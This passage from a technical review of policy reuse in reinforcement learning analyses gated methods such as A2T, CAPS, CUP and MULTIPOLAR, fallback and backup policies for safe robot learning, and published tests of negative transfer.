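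*REX-RAG* (2025) applies a similar correction to a model that works with retrieved documents. A fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the trajectories comes from the policy in training and the rest from a second policy, where $\alpha$ is here the ratio of the second amount to the first. The weights use the balance heuristic, which divides the probability under the policy in training by the probability under the whole mixture. By the argument above, no weight can exceed $1+\alpha$.

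A2T mixes at every step, so it doesn't get this protection for whole episodes. An engineer could add it by letting the fallback act alone in, say, one episode in ten, which would limit each episode's weight to 10. But on the wet ramp, the untrained fallback would fall in half of those episodes.

### When another policy takes over completely

Some systems give the learner no weight in certain states. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), robots learn to walk with the help of a backup policy. The learner acts as long as the robot's height and tilt stay close to an upright pose. When they don't, the backup policy takes over and tries to bring the robot back to that range. The bound $1/w_B$ is useless here, because the learner's weight is 0 in every state where the backup acts.

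Their solution is to count only the steps at which the learner acted. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the learner acted at step $t$ and 0 if the backup did. For a learner with policy $\pi_L$ and parameters $\theta$, their theorem states that

$$\frac{\partial J^{\text{mix}}}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[R \sum_{t} m_t\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_L(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

$J^{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return of the learner and backup together, and $R$ is the return of a single run. The return includes the rewards from every step, even those the backup controlled, so the learner's training still accounts for the consequences of bringing the robot into a state that triggers a takeover.

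The proof starts from the probability of a run, which is the product of the probability of the starting state, the learner's action probabilities at its own steps, the backup's action probabilities at the other steps, and the probabilities of what the environment does in response to each action. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the learner's terms depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient and the agent doesn't need to know the backup's probabilities.

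The same reasoning applies to a mixture that draws one policy per step, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the fallback's parameters. In the two-action example, the fallback acts one time in five, and counting only its own steps gives $0.2 \times (-0.25) = -0.05$, the plain gradient from the table. This gradient has the right direction, but it shrinks as the fallback's weight falls, which A2T's as-if update was meant to avoid.

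Importance weights can't serve the same purpose when the backup is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same action in a given state. For example, a walking robot's learner draws its joint commands from a bell curve, which has a probability density at every point. A backup controller that returns one exact command has no density, so the importance weight, which is the ratio of the two policies' densities, is undefined and can't be capped.

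With a finite list of actions, the ratio exists, but the correction still fails when an action never occurs in the data, because no weight can make up for the missing samples. If the other policy in the two-action example always picked the bad action and the fallback never acted, every sample would contain the bad action with a weight of 0.5. With a baseline of 0, the gradient would be $+0.25$ instead of $-0.25$.

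Daneshmand and colleagues also tried importance weights with a backup that sampled its actions from a distribution. The learner and backup acted so differently that most of the weights were close to zero. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the effective sample size of the weighted backup steps never exceeded 0.5% of their actual number. They then trained with weights capped at 10. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, this version reached a reward of 793, compared with 1,325 for the gradient from the theorem. On a model of the Go1 robot dog, it reached 4,884, compared with 5,243, and on HalfCheetah there was no clear difference. Even without a cap, this per-step weighting gives a biased estimate of the gradient of $J^{\text{mix}}$, because it adds terms for the backup's steps that don't belong in that gradient.

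The theorem requires that the state alone decide who acts, a condition many safety systems don't meet. Some filters replace the learner's proposed action only if it seems dangerous. The chance of a replacement then depends on the learner's parameters, so the steps that the formula leaves out also contribute to the gradient. Suppose a filter replaces every proposal to go fast with waiting, which has a reward of 2, while going slow has a reward of 1. For a learner that proposes each speed half the time, the correct gradient on the logit for going fast is $+0.25$. Counting only the steps without a replacement gives $-0.25$ with a baseline of 0.

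An agent with such a filter can record the actions its learner proposed and treat the filter as part of the environment. Daneshmand and colleagues call this kind of relabelling a source of bias in on-policy learning. For the basic REINFORCE gradient, that claim seems too strong. When the backup acts regardless of what the learner proposes, the proposal has no effect on the return, so its contribution to the gradient averages out to zero and adds noise but no bias.

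Another limitation is that the theorem gives the gradient for learner and backup together, while an engineer may care about how the learner does alone. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the two returns differ by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\beta$ is the share of time (discounted) that the learner would spend outside the region if it acted alone. The bound is very loose, with a factor of about 200,000 in front of $\beta$ for their settings. The measured gap was close to zero on HalfCheetah and Ant by the end of training. On Go1, the return was 5,384 with the backup, which still acted on about 5% of steps, and 4,800 without it.

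A correct gradient also didn't guarantee a better policy. With an ordinary learned critic, it gave the lowest reward of all the variants on HalfCheetah. The biased version, which treated the backup's actions as the learner's own, earned rewards competitive with or higher than the full system's on HalfCheetah and Go1, but with several times as many falls. One reason the correct gradient can fall short is that it gives the learner no direct guidance in states where the backup acts. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore added a term that makes the learner imitate the backup, but only in takeovers that returned the robot to the safe region. This raised the reward on Ant by 2,524. Like A2T's fallback, the learner benefits from copying another policy, but here the agent first checks that the other policy succeeded.

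### Why Q-learning copes better

In A2T's Q-learning version, the gate mixes action values into a combined estimate $Q_T$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent sees a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$ and calculates

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s', a').$$

The agent moves the fallback's estimate $Q_B(s,a)$ towards the target $y$ and adjusts the gate so that $Q_T(s,a)$ moves towards $y$ too. To keep $y$ steady, the agent calculates it with an older copy of the two networks. The fallback's error, $y - Q_B(s,a)$, doesn't include the weight the gate gives the fallback, so the fallback again learns at full speed even when that weight is close to zero.

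Q-learning needs no correction for which policy chose the action, because the value it estimates for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the same whichever policy picked $a$. In the two-action example, the fallback's estimates would approach 1 and 2 even though the agent takes the bad action nine times as often. The estimate for the good action would converge more slowly.

But the agent still has to try each action. If $Q_T$ ranks going fast above going slow on the ramp, the robot goes slow there only when it explores. If one move in ten is random, divided equally between the two speeds, the robot goes slow on one visit in twenty. If it never tries an action in some state, the network extrapolates that action's value from other cases, and the maximum in $y$ will select the estimate if it is too high. A network of limited size also tends to fit the frequent cases best, and the combined policy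 determines which cases those are.

A2T adds a weakness of its own by taking the maximum over $Q_T$, which contains the sources' errors. Suppose source A again values going fast on the dry ramp at +5 and going slow at +1, while an untrained fallback values both at 0. With equal weights, $Q_T$ is 2.5 for going fast and 0.5 for going slow. On the floor just before the ramp, the fallback learns (without discounting) that moving on is worth 2.5, although the best the robot can achieve is +1. The error disappears only after the agent has learned the correct values on the ramp. With a good source, the same mechanism helps because the fallback gets useful values for later states before it has learned them.

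Q-learning can also handle takeovers by a backup policy. Daneshmand and colleagues describe an earlier system, Recovery RL, that stores the action the learner proposed even when the backup carried out a different one. They accept this for Q-learning, where the backup is treated as part of the environment. The learner then estimates what happens when it proposes an action with the backup present. A robot could correctly learn that proposing to go fast on the wet ramp is harmless, because the backup always stops it, and then fall the first time it operates without the backup.

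## Learning where to reject a source policy

The robot's source policies are frozen, so it can't retrain them to choose more cautious actions on the wet ramp. It can only learn to give them less weight there, and A2T does this with its gate.

### What one trip teaches the gate

The gate's update needs the gradient of $\log \pi_T(a)$, the log-probability of the action taken, with respect to each score $z_i$. Raising $z_i$ increases the weight $w_i$ and takes weight from the other policies in proportion to what they have. The probability of action $a$ under the combined policy therefore changes at the rate

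$$\frac{\partial \pi_T(a)}{\partial z_i} = w_i\,\pi_i(a) - w_i \sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(a) = w_i\,\bigl(\pi_i(a) - \pi_T(a)\bigr),$$

and dividing by $\pi_T(a)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_T(a)}{\partial z_i} = w_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_T(a)} - 1\right).$$

The gradient is positive for a policy that gives the action a higher probability than the combination does, and negative for one that gives it a lower probability. The gate then multiplies this gradient by how much better or worse the outcome was than the baseline.

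On the ramp with equal weights, the robot goes fast with probability 0.733 and its mean return is −7.07. With that mean as the baseline, a fall (−10) is 2.93 below it and a slow trip (+1) is 8.07 above it.

| | Source A | Source B | Learned fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient after going fast | +0.076 | +0.030 | −0.106 |
| Push on the score after the fall | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.31 |
| Gradient after going slow | −0.208 | −0.083 | +0.292 |
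| Push on the score after the slow trip | −1.68 | −0.67 | +2.35 |
| Average push per trip | −0.61 | −0.24 | +0.86 |

The slow trip changes the scores more than the fall does, because the baseline is already close to the return from a fall. The baseline is that low only because the robot has fallen before. A slow trip also returns +1 on a dry ramp, so the robot can't learn from slow trips alone that this ramp is wet. The robot must experience the harm a source does, either here or in states that the gate's network treats as similar, before the gate can reject the source for that harm.

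The average push equals $w_i$ times the advantage of letting policy $i$ choose the next action and following the combined policy afterwards. For source A, this is $\tfrac{1}{3}(-8.9 + 7.07) = -0.61$. The gate therefore moves weight towards policies that do better than the combined policy, but it learns slowly about any policy with a small weight.

A gate that mixes action values learns something different. Its push on score $i$ is proportional to

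$$\bigl(y - Q_T(s,a)\bigr)\,w_i\,\bigl(Q_i(s,a) - Q_T(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the Q-learning target. This favours sources that predict returns accurately, whichever action they would have chosen. In the earlier example with source A's dry-ramp values of +5 and +1, an untrained fallback at 0 and equal weights, the push on source A's score after a fall is −15.6. After a slow trip it is +0.125, because source A predicted the return of +1 correctly, even though it would have gone fast.

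### How the gate can fail

The total return alone rarely shows why a gate is failing, so an engineer should also log the gate's weights for each part of the task and let the fallback act alone in occasional test episodes (in simulation, if a failure would have serious consequences).

On the wet ramp, the untrained fallback happens to beat both sources. In many tasks it won't, because acting at random usually does worse than following a mediocre source. The fallback's advantage is then negative, and the gate cuts its weight from the first updates. The as-if update keeps the fallback learning, but the gate responds slowly as it improves. In the logs, the fallback's weight drops early and stays low, and the agent's return levels off near that of the best source, while the fallback's test return rises above that level. If the test return also stays low, the problem is in the fallback's training,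 not the gate.

A gate's weights can also settle before the robot has encountered rare states. Suppose the ramp is wet on one trip in 200 and the robot follows source A, which goes fast nine times in ten. The first fall then comes after about 220 trips on average, and by then the gate may have given source A nearly all the weight on every ramp. The warning sign is that the weights become lopsided early, even in states the robot has hardly visited. Later, isolated failures occur when a source has a high weight.

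Once a source's weight is very small, it changes very slowly. Suppose there is one source and a fallback, the source's return in some state is 5 higher than the fallback's, and the gate's step size is 0.1. If the gate follows the average gradient, the source's weight takes about 25 updates to rise from 0.05 to 0.5, but about 1,000 to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. This problem appears in the logs as a weight that stays near zero even though a critic's estimates, or test runs with the source, show that the source would do better.

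The actor-critic version in *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* reduces this problem by dividing the gate's gradient by its own magnitude, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. This works when one policy has nearly all the weight, but if two policies share it, the gradient mostly affects those two and a third policy's weight still hardly changes. The division also makes a faint preference for an action count as much as a strong one, so with three or more actions the average update can point in the wrong direction.

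Finally, learning to reject a source in one place can make the gate reject it in others. The gate is one network with shared parameters, so a fall on the ramp can also lower source A's score on the dry floor, where source A was useful. In the logs, source A's weight then drops in places where nothing went wrong, shortly after failures elsewhere. This drop alone doesn't prove a fault, because the fallback may have learned the source's behavior and replaced it, as in the corridor task. If the return on the floor dips at the same time, the gate has rejected the source too widely.

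### Choosing a policy for a whole episode

An older method needs no gate network. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, let the agent pick one policy before each episode, either a source or the policy it is learning. The choice depends on the average gain $W_j$, the discounted reward per episode that policy $j$ has brought so far:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_k e^{\tau W_k}}.$$

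The parameter $\tau$ starts at 0, which gives every policy the same chance of being chosen. It grows with each episode, so the agent increasingly prefers the policies with the highest gain. If the agent chooses a source policy, it begins the episode by following that policy. The probability of following it shrinks by 5% at each step, so after about 14 steps the agent follows the learned policy about half the time.

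The method needs repeated episodes and an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen by other policies. It also assumes that the tasks differ only in their rewards. The wet ramp breaks this assumption because its dynamics have changed.

Fernández and Veloso tested the method on a simulated robot in a grid of office rooms. When the agent had to reuse one source policy with a very different goal, its average gain stayed below 0.05 over 2,000 episodes, worse than learning from scratch. When the agent could choose among three such policies and its own, it learned that the sources were useless and did about as well as a from-scratch learner that never explores at random, whose gain reached almost 0.1. But from-scratch learners that did explore at random ended with a higher gain, so rejecting the sources only brought the agent back to a weak baseline.

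This may explain why the method looks worse in a later comparison. In *Context-Aware Policy Reuse*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2018) compared it with Q-learning that explored at random and found negative transfer on a navigation task that none of the sources quite matched.

A gain for the whole episode also can't show where a source fails. If source A crosses the floor well and then falls on the ramp, its gain combines both results, and the agent either keeps source A for both parts or drops it for both. The learned policy is at a further disadvantage because its gain is an average over all the episodes in which the agent chose it, so early failures keep lowering that average long after the policy has improved. Fernández and Veloso (2012) compare the choice of policy to a gambler's choice among slot machines whose payouts change over time in their journal version, *Learning domain structure through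 probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*.

The journal version also claims a lower bound on the expected gain during learning, under certain conditions. The bound builds on the idea of a sufficiently similar source, one whose reuse earns more than a set fraction of the best possible gain. It is useful to an agent with a good library of source policies, but it can't protect an agent whose sources are all bad.

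*Clustering Markov Decision Processes for Continual Transfer* (2013) raises the more basic criticism that the 2006 work never concretely defined the goal of policy reuse, which makes it hard to say what a guarantee should cover. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) has a narrower goal. It is meant for agents without time to learn a full policy, so it chooses only among stored policies.

### Learning when to stop following a source

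Li and colleagues designed their own system, CAPS, to decide state by state whether to follow a source policy. It treats each source as an *option*, a policy that the agent follows for several steps until a learned stopping rule ends it. The agent also has one extra option for each action, which always takes that action. These extra options serve as a learned fallback. In the ramp example, the robot could follow source A across the floor, then switch to the option "always slow".

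CAPS learns a value $Q(s,o)$ for following option $o$ from state $s$. After each step, it updates every option that would have taken the same action, so one trip provides information about several sources. A separate parameter $\theta_o(s)$ sets the probability $\beta_o(s)$ of stopping, through an S-shaped function that maps any number to a probability. The update is

$$\theta_o \leftarrow \theta_o - \alpha_\beta\,\beta_o(1-\beta_o)\,\bigl(Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o')\bigr).$$

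When another option has a higher value, the bracketed term is negative and the agent becomes more likely to stop the current option. Suppose a source always goes fast on the wet ramp, and CAPS has learned that going fast there is worth −10 and going slow is worth +1. With the step size of 0.2 from the paper's grid experiments, one update raises the probability of stopping from 0.50 to 0.63. The difference of 11 comes from learned values, so CAPS also has to fall before it can learn to reject the source there.

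The paper proves that CAPS converges to an optimal policy whatever source policies it receives, because the single-action options make every action available in every state. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and an agent that tries every option in every state infinitely often.

The guarantee applies only to the end of learning, and plain Q-learning has the same guarantee. It doesn't limit how long a bad source policy delays the agent or how much harm the policy does before then, and the last condition requires the robot to keep trying the fast option on the wet ramp. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the paper's own experiments, because the grid tests used constant step sizes and the video-game tests used neural networks instead of a table of values.

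CAPS settled on a worse policy in both the grid and the video game when the probability of stopping was fixed at 0.5, so the stopping rule does matter. Li and colleagues also mention a weakness of the single-action options. If there are far more actions than sources, the agent seldom tries a source when it explores, and it may miss a useful one.

### Letting a critic choose

CAPS can't handle continuous actions such as torques, because it would need an option for each of infinitely many actions. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2022), in *CUP*, avoid this by using the critic that many learning algorithms train anyway. Here the critic estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$ of the policy the agent is learning. In each state, CUP compares the candidates by the average estimate of the actions they would take:

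$$\pi_g(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[\tilde Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

(The full formula adds a bonus for randomness.) The candidates are all the sources and the learned policy. The candidate that scores highest in a state becomes the *guidance policy* there, and a penalty pulls the learned policy towards it, more strongly where the estimated advantage is larger. If no source beats the learned policy in a state, the penalty there is zero.

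The comparison is close to the one behind the average push on A2T's scores, but without the factor $w_i$. A source therefore can't get stuck at a tiny weight, and one that CUP hasn't selected for a long time can be selected again as soon as the critic's estimates change. Unlike A2T, CUP lets only the learned policy act, so a bad source can worsen the robot's behavior through imitation but never controls it directly.

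The weak point is the critic. Suppose the robot hasn't seen the wet ramp yet, and the critic generalises from dry ramps and values going fast at +5 and going slow at +1. Source A then scores 4.6, source B 4.2 and the untrained fallback 3.0, so the fallback learns to imitate source A. After enough falls, the critic has the correct values of −10 for going fast and +1 for going slow. The fallback then scores −4.5, higher than both sources, so the imitation stops.

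Zhang, Li and Zhang prove a bound for an imperfect critic. If its estimates are wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in every state and for every action, then

$$V^{\pi_g}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(s) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi$ is the current learned policy. The factor 2 arises because the critic may overrate the winner by $\epsilon$ and underrate the learned policy by $\epsilon$. The loss can recur at every step, which gives the division by $1-\gamma$.

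The paper describes this as guaranteed improvement, but the guarantee holds only if the critic is perfect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic error of 0.1 allows a loss of 20. It is also hard to justify a bound on the error in every state, because that includes states the robot has never visited, where it most needs protection.

A second theorem covers the learned policy that results from the imitation, and it is much looser. If the learned policy differs from the guidance policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of at most $\delta$, it can lose a further

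$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\delta}\;R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

leaving out the terms for randomness. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 118 times the largest reward, although no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest reward. Both theorems compare the agent with its own previous policy, so neither rules out learning more slowly than from scratch.

Useless sources did little damage in experiments. When Zhang, Li and Zhang gave CUP only three random policies as sources, it learned about as fast as it did without any. Adding up to three random policies to a useful set made no difference, while adding four or five slightly reduced performance. They attribute this to the critic being more likely to overrate a policy when there are more candidates. But a source that is consistently wrong could do more harm than a random one.

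*IOB* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends CUP in two ways. The agent takes the lowest estimate of four critics, which counteracts overrating. At each step, the guidance policy also chooses the action with probability 0.2, so that useful sources provide experience directly. Because a new critic's estimates are random, the agent uses the guidance only after 250,000 steps. This delay sensibly guards against settling too early, but it can't help with states that are still rare by then. IOB's theorems are the same as CUP's.

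The IOB paper measures *forward transfer*, the area between a method's success curve and that of the from-scratch baseline, divided by the area above the baseline's curve. Zero means no benefit, and a negative value means negative transfer. Across six tasks with a simulated robot arm, forward transfer averaged 0.48 for IOB, 0.24 for CUP and −0.22 for MULTIPOLAR, which has a learned correction but no state-dependent gate. MULTIPOLAR probably never succeeded on four of the six tasks. These results come from the paper that introduced IOB, which used five runs per method.

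Li and colleagues attribute IOB's lead over CUP to letting the guidance policy act. But CUP as published takes the lower of two critics' estimates, so the two extra critics may explain part of the difference. Letting the guidance policy act too often made the results worse, because the critic then had to evaluate the learned policy using experience mostly from other policies.

*ABI* (2026) studies when one frozen critic can rank short sequences of actions for a policy it wasn't trained on. Instead of the largest error anywhere, which the CUP bound uses, it considers the spread of errors among the candidates. If the critic overrates every candidate by 10, the CUP bound allows a loss of 2,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, yet the ranking is still correct. The ranking can go wrong only if the critic overrates some candidates more than others, or if the candidates lead to states where the two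 policies' later returns differ by different amounts. This condition is more realistic than requiring a small error everywhere, but a critic trained on dry ramps would still fail it because it overrates going fast far more than going slow.

A critic can also select among the actions that a single robot policy proposes. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with training the policy to produce actions that the critic values highly. Selection is limited to actions the policy already proposes, and a gate without a fallback has the same limit on the ramp. Training can go beyond those actions, but it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the critic's errors.

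### Rejecting sources in unfamiliar states

All the methods so far learn from returns, so they can reject a source only after something has gone wrong. Gating by uncertainty is meant to act earlier by relying less on a policy wherever the agent has little experience.

García and Fernández's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of a state by its distance from the states the agent already knows. More distant states have a higher estimated probability of failure. The agent uses this risk to decide how much to explore and when to rely on a teacher's advice. The method needs a meaningful distance between states and assumes that the dynamics are smooth enough for nearby states to respond similarly to the same action.

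The robot can become cautious before its first fall on the wet ramp if its state includes a moisture reading, because the wet ramp is then far from every dry one. If the state includes only position and speed, the wet ramp looks familiar and the estimated risk stays low. The rule can also be too cautious, for example by treating a newly painted corridor as dangerous because its colours are unfamiliar.

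An agent can instead estimate uncertainty with a statistical model. One of the 15 studies in Patil and Ghofrani's review limits reuse with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions have error margins that widen away from the data. According to the review, this method needed less experience than its from-scratch baseline on continuous control tasks. This experimental result doesn't guarantee improvement. A narrow margin means only that the agent has seen similar cases, so the agent still needs returns to find out whether a source does well in them.

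## Testing the protection, and what published tests found

The proofs about policy reuse don't rule out large losses during learning, so only experiments can show how well a gate and a fallback protect an agent. The basic experiment deliberately gives the agent bad sources and compares it with the from-scratch baseline. If the protection works, the two should learn about equally fast.

### A2T with deliberately bad sources

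*Attend, Adapt and Transfer* contains early tests of this kind. One uses a puddle world, a grid where the agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal worth +10 and receives penalties on the way. Rajendran and colleagues made a bad source policy by training a policy on this same task and then reversing the sign of the weights in its output layer. If the output passes through a softmax, the reversal makes each action's new probability proportional to the inverse of its old one. For example, a policy that went north with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01 would now go north with probability 0.003 and in each other direction with probability 0.33.

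The other tests use Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. One bad source was a network trained on Pong with the sign of every reward reversed, so it had learned to lose. The other was the network trained on Freeway. Rajendran and colleagues had already confirmed that the Freeway network could do harm by starting a learner from its weights, continuing training on Pong, and observing negative transfer.

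In all three tests, the A2T agent with a bad source learned about as fast as the from-scratch baseline. When it also had a good source, it learned much faster than the baseline. But the good source was a policy already trained on the target task, which an engineer would rarely have.

The reward-reversed network was probably easy to reject. A gate that mixes action values gives more weight to sources that predict returns accurately, and this network predicts high returns just when the agent is about to lose points. A harder test would be a source whose values are accurate in most states but rank the wrong action first in a few.

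The Pong results also rest on few runs. Each curve averages two random seeds, and the researchers kept the better of two learning rates for each curve. They treated the baseline the same way, but this selection still favours methods with more variable results, because the better of two equally good, independent results lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With only two seeds per curve, moderate negative transfer could easily have gone unnoticed.

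In a harder version of Pong, the agent stored only about a tenth of the steps that brought a reward, which slowed the from-scratch learner considerably. A2T did better, while a learner that started from a bad network's weights was still doing poorly after 20 epochs. The paper counts this as another case of avoiding negative transfer, but the A2T agent had a perfect Pong source as well as the bad one, and the perfect source may explain the whole result.

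### What the fallback and the gate each contributed

A better test of the fallback uses a source that has learned only part of the task. Rajendran and colleagues gave A2T a partly trained Pong network with an average score of 8, together with a bad source. The agent learned faster than the from-scratch baseline and A2T with the bad source alone, but more slowly than A2T with a perfect source. Choosing one of the two source networks for each whole game could not have averaged more than 8. Rajendran and colleagues therefore credit the fallback with skills that neither source had.

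Rajendran and colleagues trained two Pong networks with part of the screen blacked out, so that one never saw the ball in the upper quadrant on its own side and the other never saw it in the lower quadrant. Alone, the networks averaged 9.2 and 8. An agent that combined them with a gate reached 17.2 after one training epoch. In a similar test on the game Breakout, an agent that combined sources scoring 42.2 and 39.8 reached 94.5 after five epochs. Neither agent had a fallback policy.

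These scores are good evidence that a gate can learn which source to follow in each state. But the ball was always visible to one of the two networks, so the scores don't test the case that makes a fallback necessary, where every source is bad in the same state. When Rajendran and colleagues added a fallback to the Pong agent, it learned faster with two partial sources than with one, and faster with one than with none.

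They also tracked the gate's weights over 30 epochs for an agent with a perfect source, the reward-reversed source and a fallback. Most of the weight was on the fallback at first, then moved to the perfect source, and later drifted back to the fallback. By the end, the gate chose between these two roughly at random, because the fallback had learned to play as well as the perfect source. The reward-reversed source had a low weight throughout. This is the desired pattern, but a plot of weights over time doesn't show whether a bad source kept a high weight in a few rare states.

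### MULTIPOLAR and AASC with poor sources

Barekatain and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests. For each of six simulated tasks, they created 100 versions with different body sizes, masses and other physical properties, and trained a policy from scratch on every version. They then tested each target version with three random sets of source policies from this pool and three seeds per set, for a total of 900 runs per method and task.

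On Hopper, they also drew sources only from the best or only from the worst policies. Zhang and colleagues repeated this design for AASC on Circle, a task that rewards an agent for running in a wide circle but requires it to stay inside a narrower strip. The table gives the average reward per episode for two lengths of training.

| Sources | MULTIPOLAR on Hopper, 1 million samples | 2 million | AASC on Circle, 250,000 steps | 500,000 |
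|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 43 | 92 | 86 | 125 |
| Four low-performing | 45 | 92 | 85 | 126 |
| Two high, two low | 98 | 208 | 132 | 142 |
| Four at random | 138 | 283 | 135 | 145 |
| Four high-performing | 214 | 420 | 156 | 158 |

With four low-performing sources, both systems performed about as well as training from scratch, and both papers conclude that their method avoids negative transfer. The AASC results are less precise than MULTIPOLAR's. If AASC's reported ranges are 95% intervals, as they are in the MULTIPOLAR paper, its result is compatible with a real loss of about ten points.

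The conclusion also depends on the definition of "low-performing", which refers to a source's final reward in its own environment. Low-performing sources scored below 1,000 on Hopper and below 120 on Circle, while the thresholds for high-performing sources were 2,000 and 150. A source that scores low in its own environment isn't necessarily harmful in the target task. In Circle, the environments differed in the agent's top speed, from 1 to 3, and the task rewards speed, so a well-trained policy from a slow environment might count as low-performing. Conversely, the policies from the dry ramps would count as high-performing, although they make the robot fall on the wet ramp.

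In these tests, AASC also had the protection of the backup policy, which overrides risky actions. According to the paper's appendix, the from-scratch learner differed from AASC only in not combining sources, so it presumably had the backup policy too. That would make the comparison fair, but the backup policy may partly explain why the two performed equally well, by stopping the poor sources' worst actions.

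On Hopper, four high-performing sources gave an average of 420, and replacing two of them with low-performing ones cut this to 208. The drop could come from adding the two bad sources or from losing two good ones. The paper doesn't include a run with only the two good sources, which would have separated these explanations.

### Negative transfer in later comparisons

Evidence of negative transfer comes from source policies that nobody chose for being good or bad. Barekatain and colleagues found that running a source policy directly on the target version usually gave poor results because the versions differed so much. The next table shows the average reward per episode over the whole longer training period.

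| Task | From scratch | A2T, four sources | MULTIPOLAR, one source | MULTIPOLAR, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 291 | 281 | 289 | 299 |
| Acrobot | −111 | −120 | −98 | −96 |
| LunarLander | 216 | 226 | 246 | 246 |
| Hopper | 92 | 126 | 152 | 283 |
| Ant | 1,500 | 1,361 | 1,432 | 1,744 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 409 | 458 | 322 | 588 |

A2T did worse than the from-scratch baseline on three of the six tasks. On CartPole the gap is within the margin of error, but on Ant the 95% intervals don't overlap. On Acrobot they overlap slightly, though A2T was clearly behind over the first half of training, at −201 against the baseline's −164. MULTIPOLAR with a single source also fell well behind on the pendulum task. Both agents had a learned fallback, so a learned fallback doesn't rule out negative transfer.

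This comparison may be somewhat unfair to A2T. Barekatain and colleagues had to adapt it to sources that return one definite action and to tasks with continuous actions. They don't mention the as-if update, so their fallback may have trained on the plain gradient, which is weak when the sources have most of the weight. They attribute A2T's weaker results to the second network it has to train and to its use of a single weight per source.

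MULTIPOLAR did badly when other researchers tested it. In the IOB experiments by Li and colleagues, where the sources had learned to reach, push and pick up objects, its forward transfer was negative on five of the six tasks. It was −0.22 even on pushing an object past a wall, where the pushing source was useful. Li and colleagues suggest that MULTIPOLAR failed where the sources were of little use or where the correction to them was hard to learn. Its parity with poor sources on Hopper, where the sources and target shared a goal, therefore doesn't carry over to sources from different tasks.

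### Equal returns with different numbers of falls

The tests with low-performing sources show nearly equal average returns, but they don't show that the agents avoided harmful actions, because an agent can make up for harm with reward earned elsewhere. Suppose one robot earns 2 points per trip on the floor because its sources are fast, but falls on the ramp in 10 of 100 trips and loses 10 points each time. Its total is 100 points, the same as that of a robot that learns from scratch, earns 1 point per trip on the floor and never falls.

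Averaging over target versions can hide harm in a similar way. If poor sources slowed learning on half of the Hoppers and sped it up on the other half, the average could still match the baseline. An engineer with one robot needs to know not only the mean but also how often reuse did harm, and by how much. Zhang and colleagues counted safety violations in their main comparison, but their table for low-performing sources gives only rewards.

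### What the 2026 review adds

Patil and Ghofrani found that gains were concentrated where tasks overlapped, or where the method gated or aligned what it reused. This fits the results above, since MULTIPOLAR did well across versions of one task and badly across different tasks. But their review doesn't independently confirm that a learned fallback works, because its 15 studies don't include the A2T, MULTIPOLAR or AASC papers. The review missed papers from machine-learning conferences, probably because its search covered only two engineering and computing databases plus citation tracing.

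Patil and Ghofrani also found that few studies matched the computing budgets of the methods they compared. Most didn't report steps, running time, hardware and earlier training in a way that allows a fair comparison, and most didn't test whether one stronger learner with the same total budget would have done as well. Patil and Ghofrani don't pool the results into an average effect because the studies differ too much, and they advise treating the review as a single reviewer's map of the evidence. They propose a benchmark that keeps the target tasks fixed while varying their overlap with the sources and how much of the sources' training counts toward the budget.

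### Baselines for a better test

An engineer can extend these experiments to fill some of their gaps. Comparing the combined policy with only one baseline isn't enough, because the policy can outperform that baseline and still do worse than another.

| Run | What a comparison with the combined policy reveals |
|---|---|
| Same learner from scratch, same number of target-task steps | whether reuse helped or did harm |
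| Each frozen source alone | whether the agent got beyond its best source |
| The trained fallback alone, without gate or sources | whether the gate now holds the agent back |
| Gate and sources without a fallback | how much the fallback contributed |

In the earlier example of a partly trained robot on the wet ramp, the combined policy had a value of −0.13, far better than the best source (−7.8) but worse than the trained fallback alone (+0.78). A comparison with only the sources would not show that they were still lowering the combined policy's value.

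The from-scratch learner should get as much tuning as the combined learner. If the combined learner trains two networks, a larger from-scratch network is also worth testing, since extra capacity alone might explain a gain.

The number of seeds also matters. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the confidence intervals in their benchmark of safe learning methods shrank as they added seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they settled on ten. In a test of reuse, each seed should give the combined agent and the baseline the same version of the task, so that the engineer can report the number of pairs in which reuse did worse.

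Whether a test finds negative transfer can depend on how long the test runs. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) defines negative transfer through *regret*, the reward an agent has lost up to step $T$ compared with the best possible policy. Transfer is negative up to that step if the ratio of regret with transfer to regret without it is above 1.

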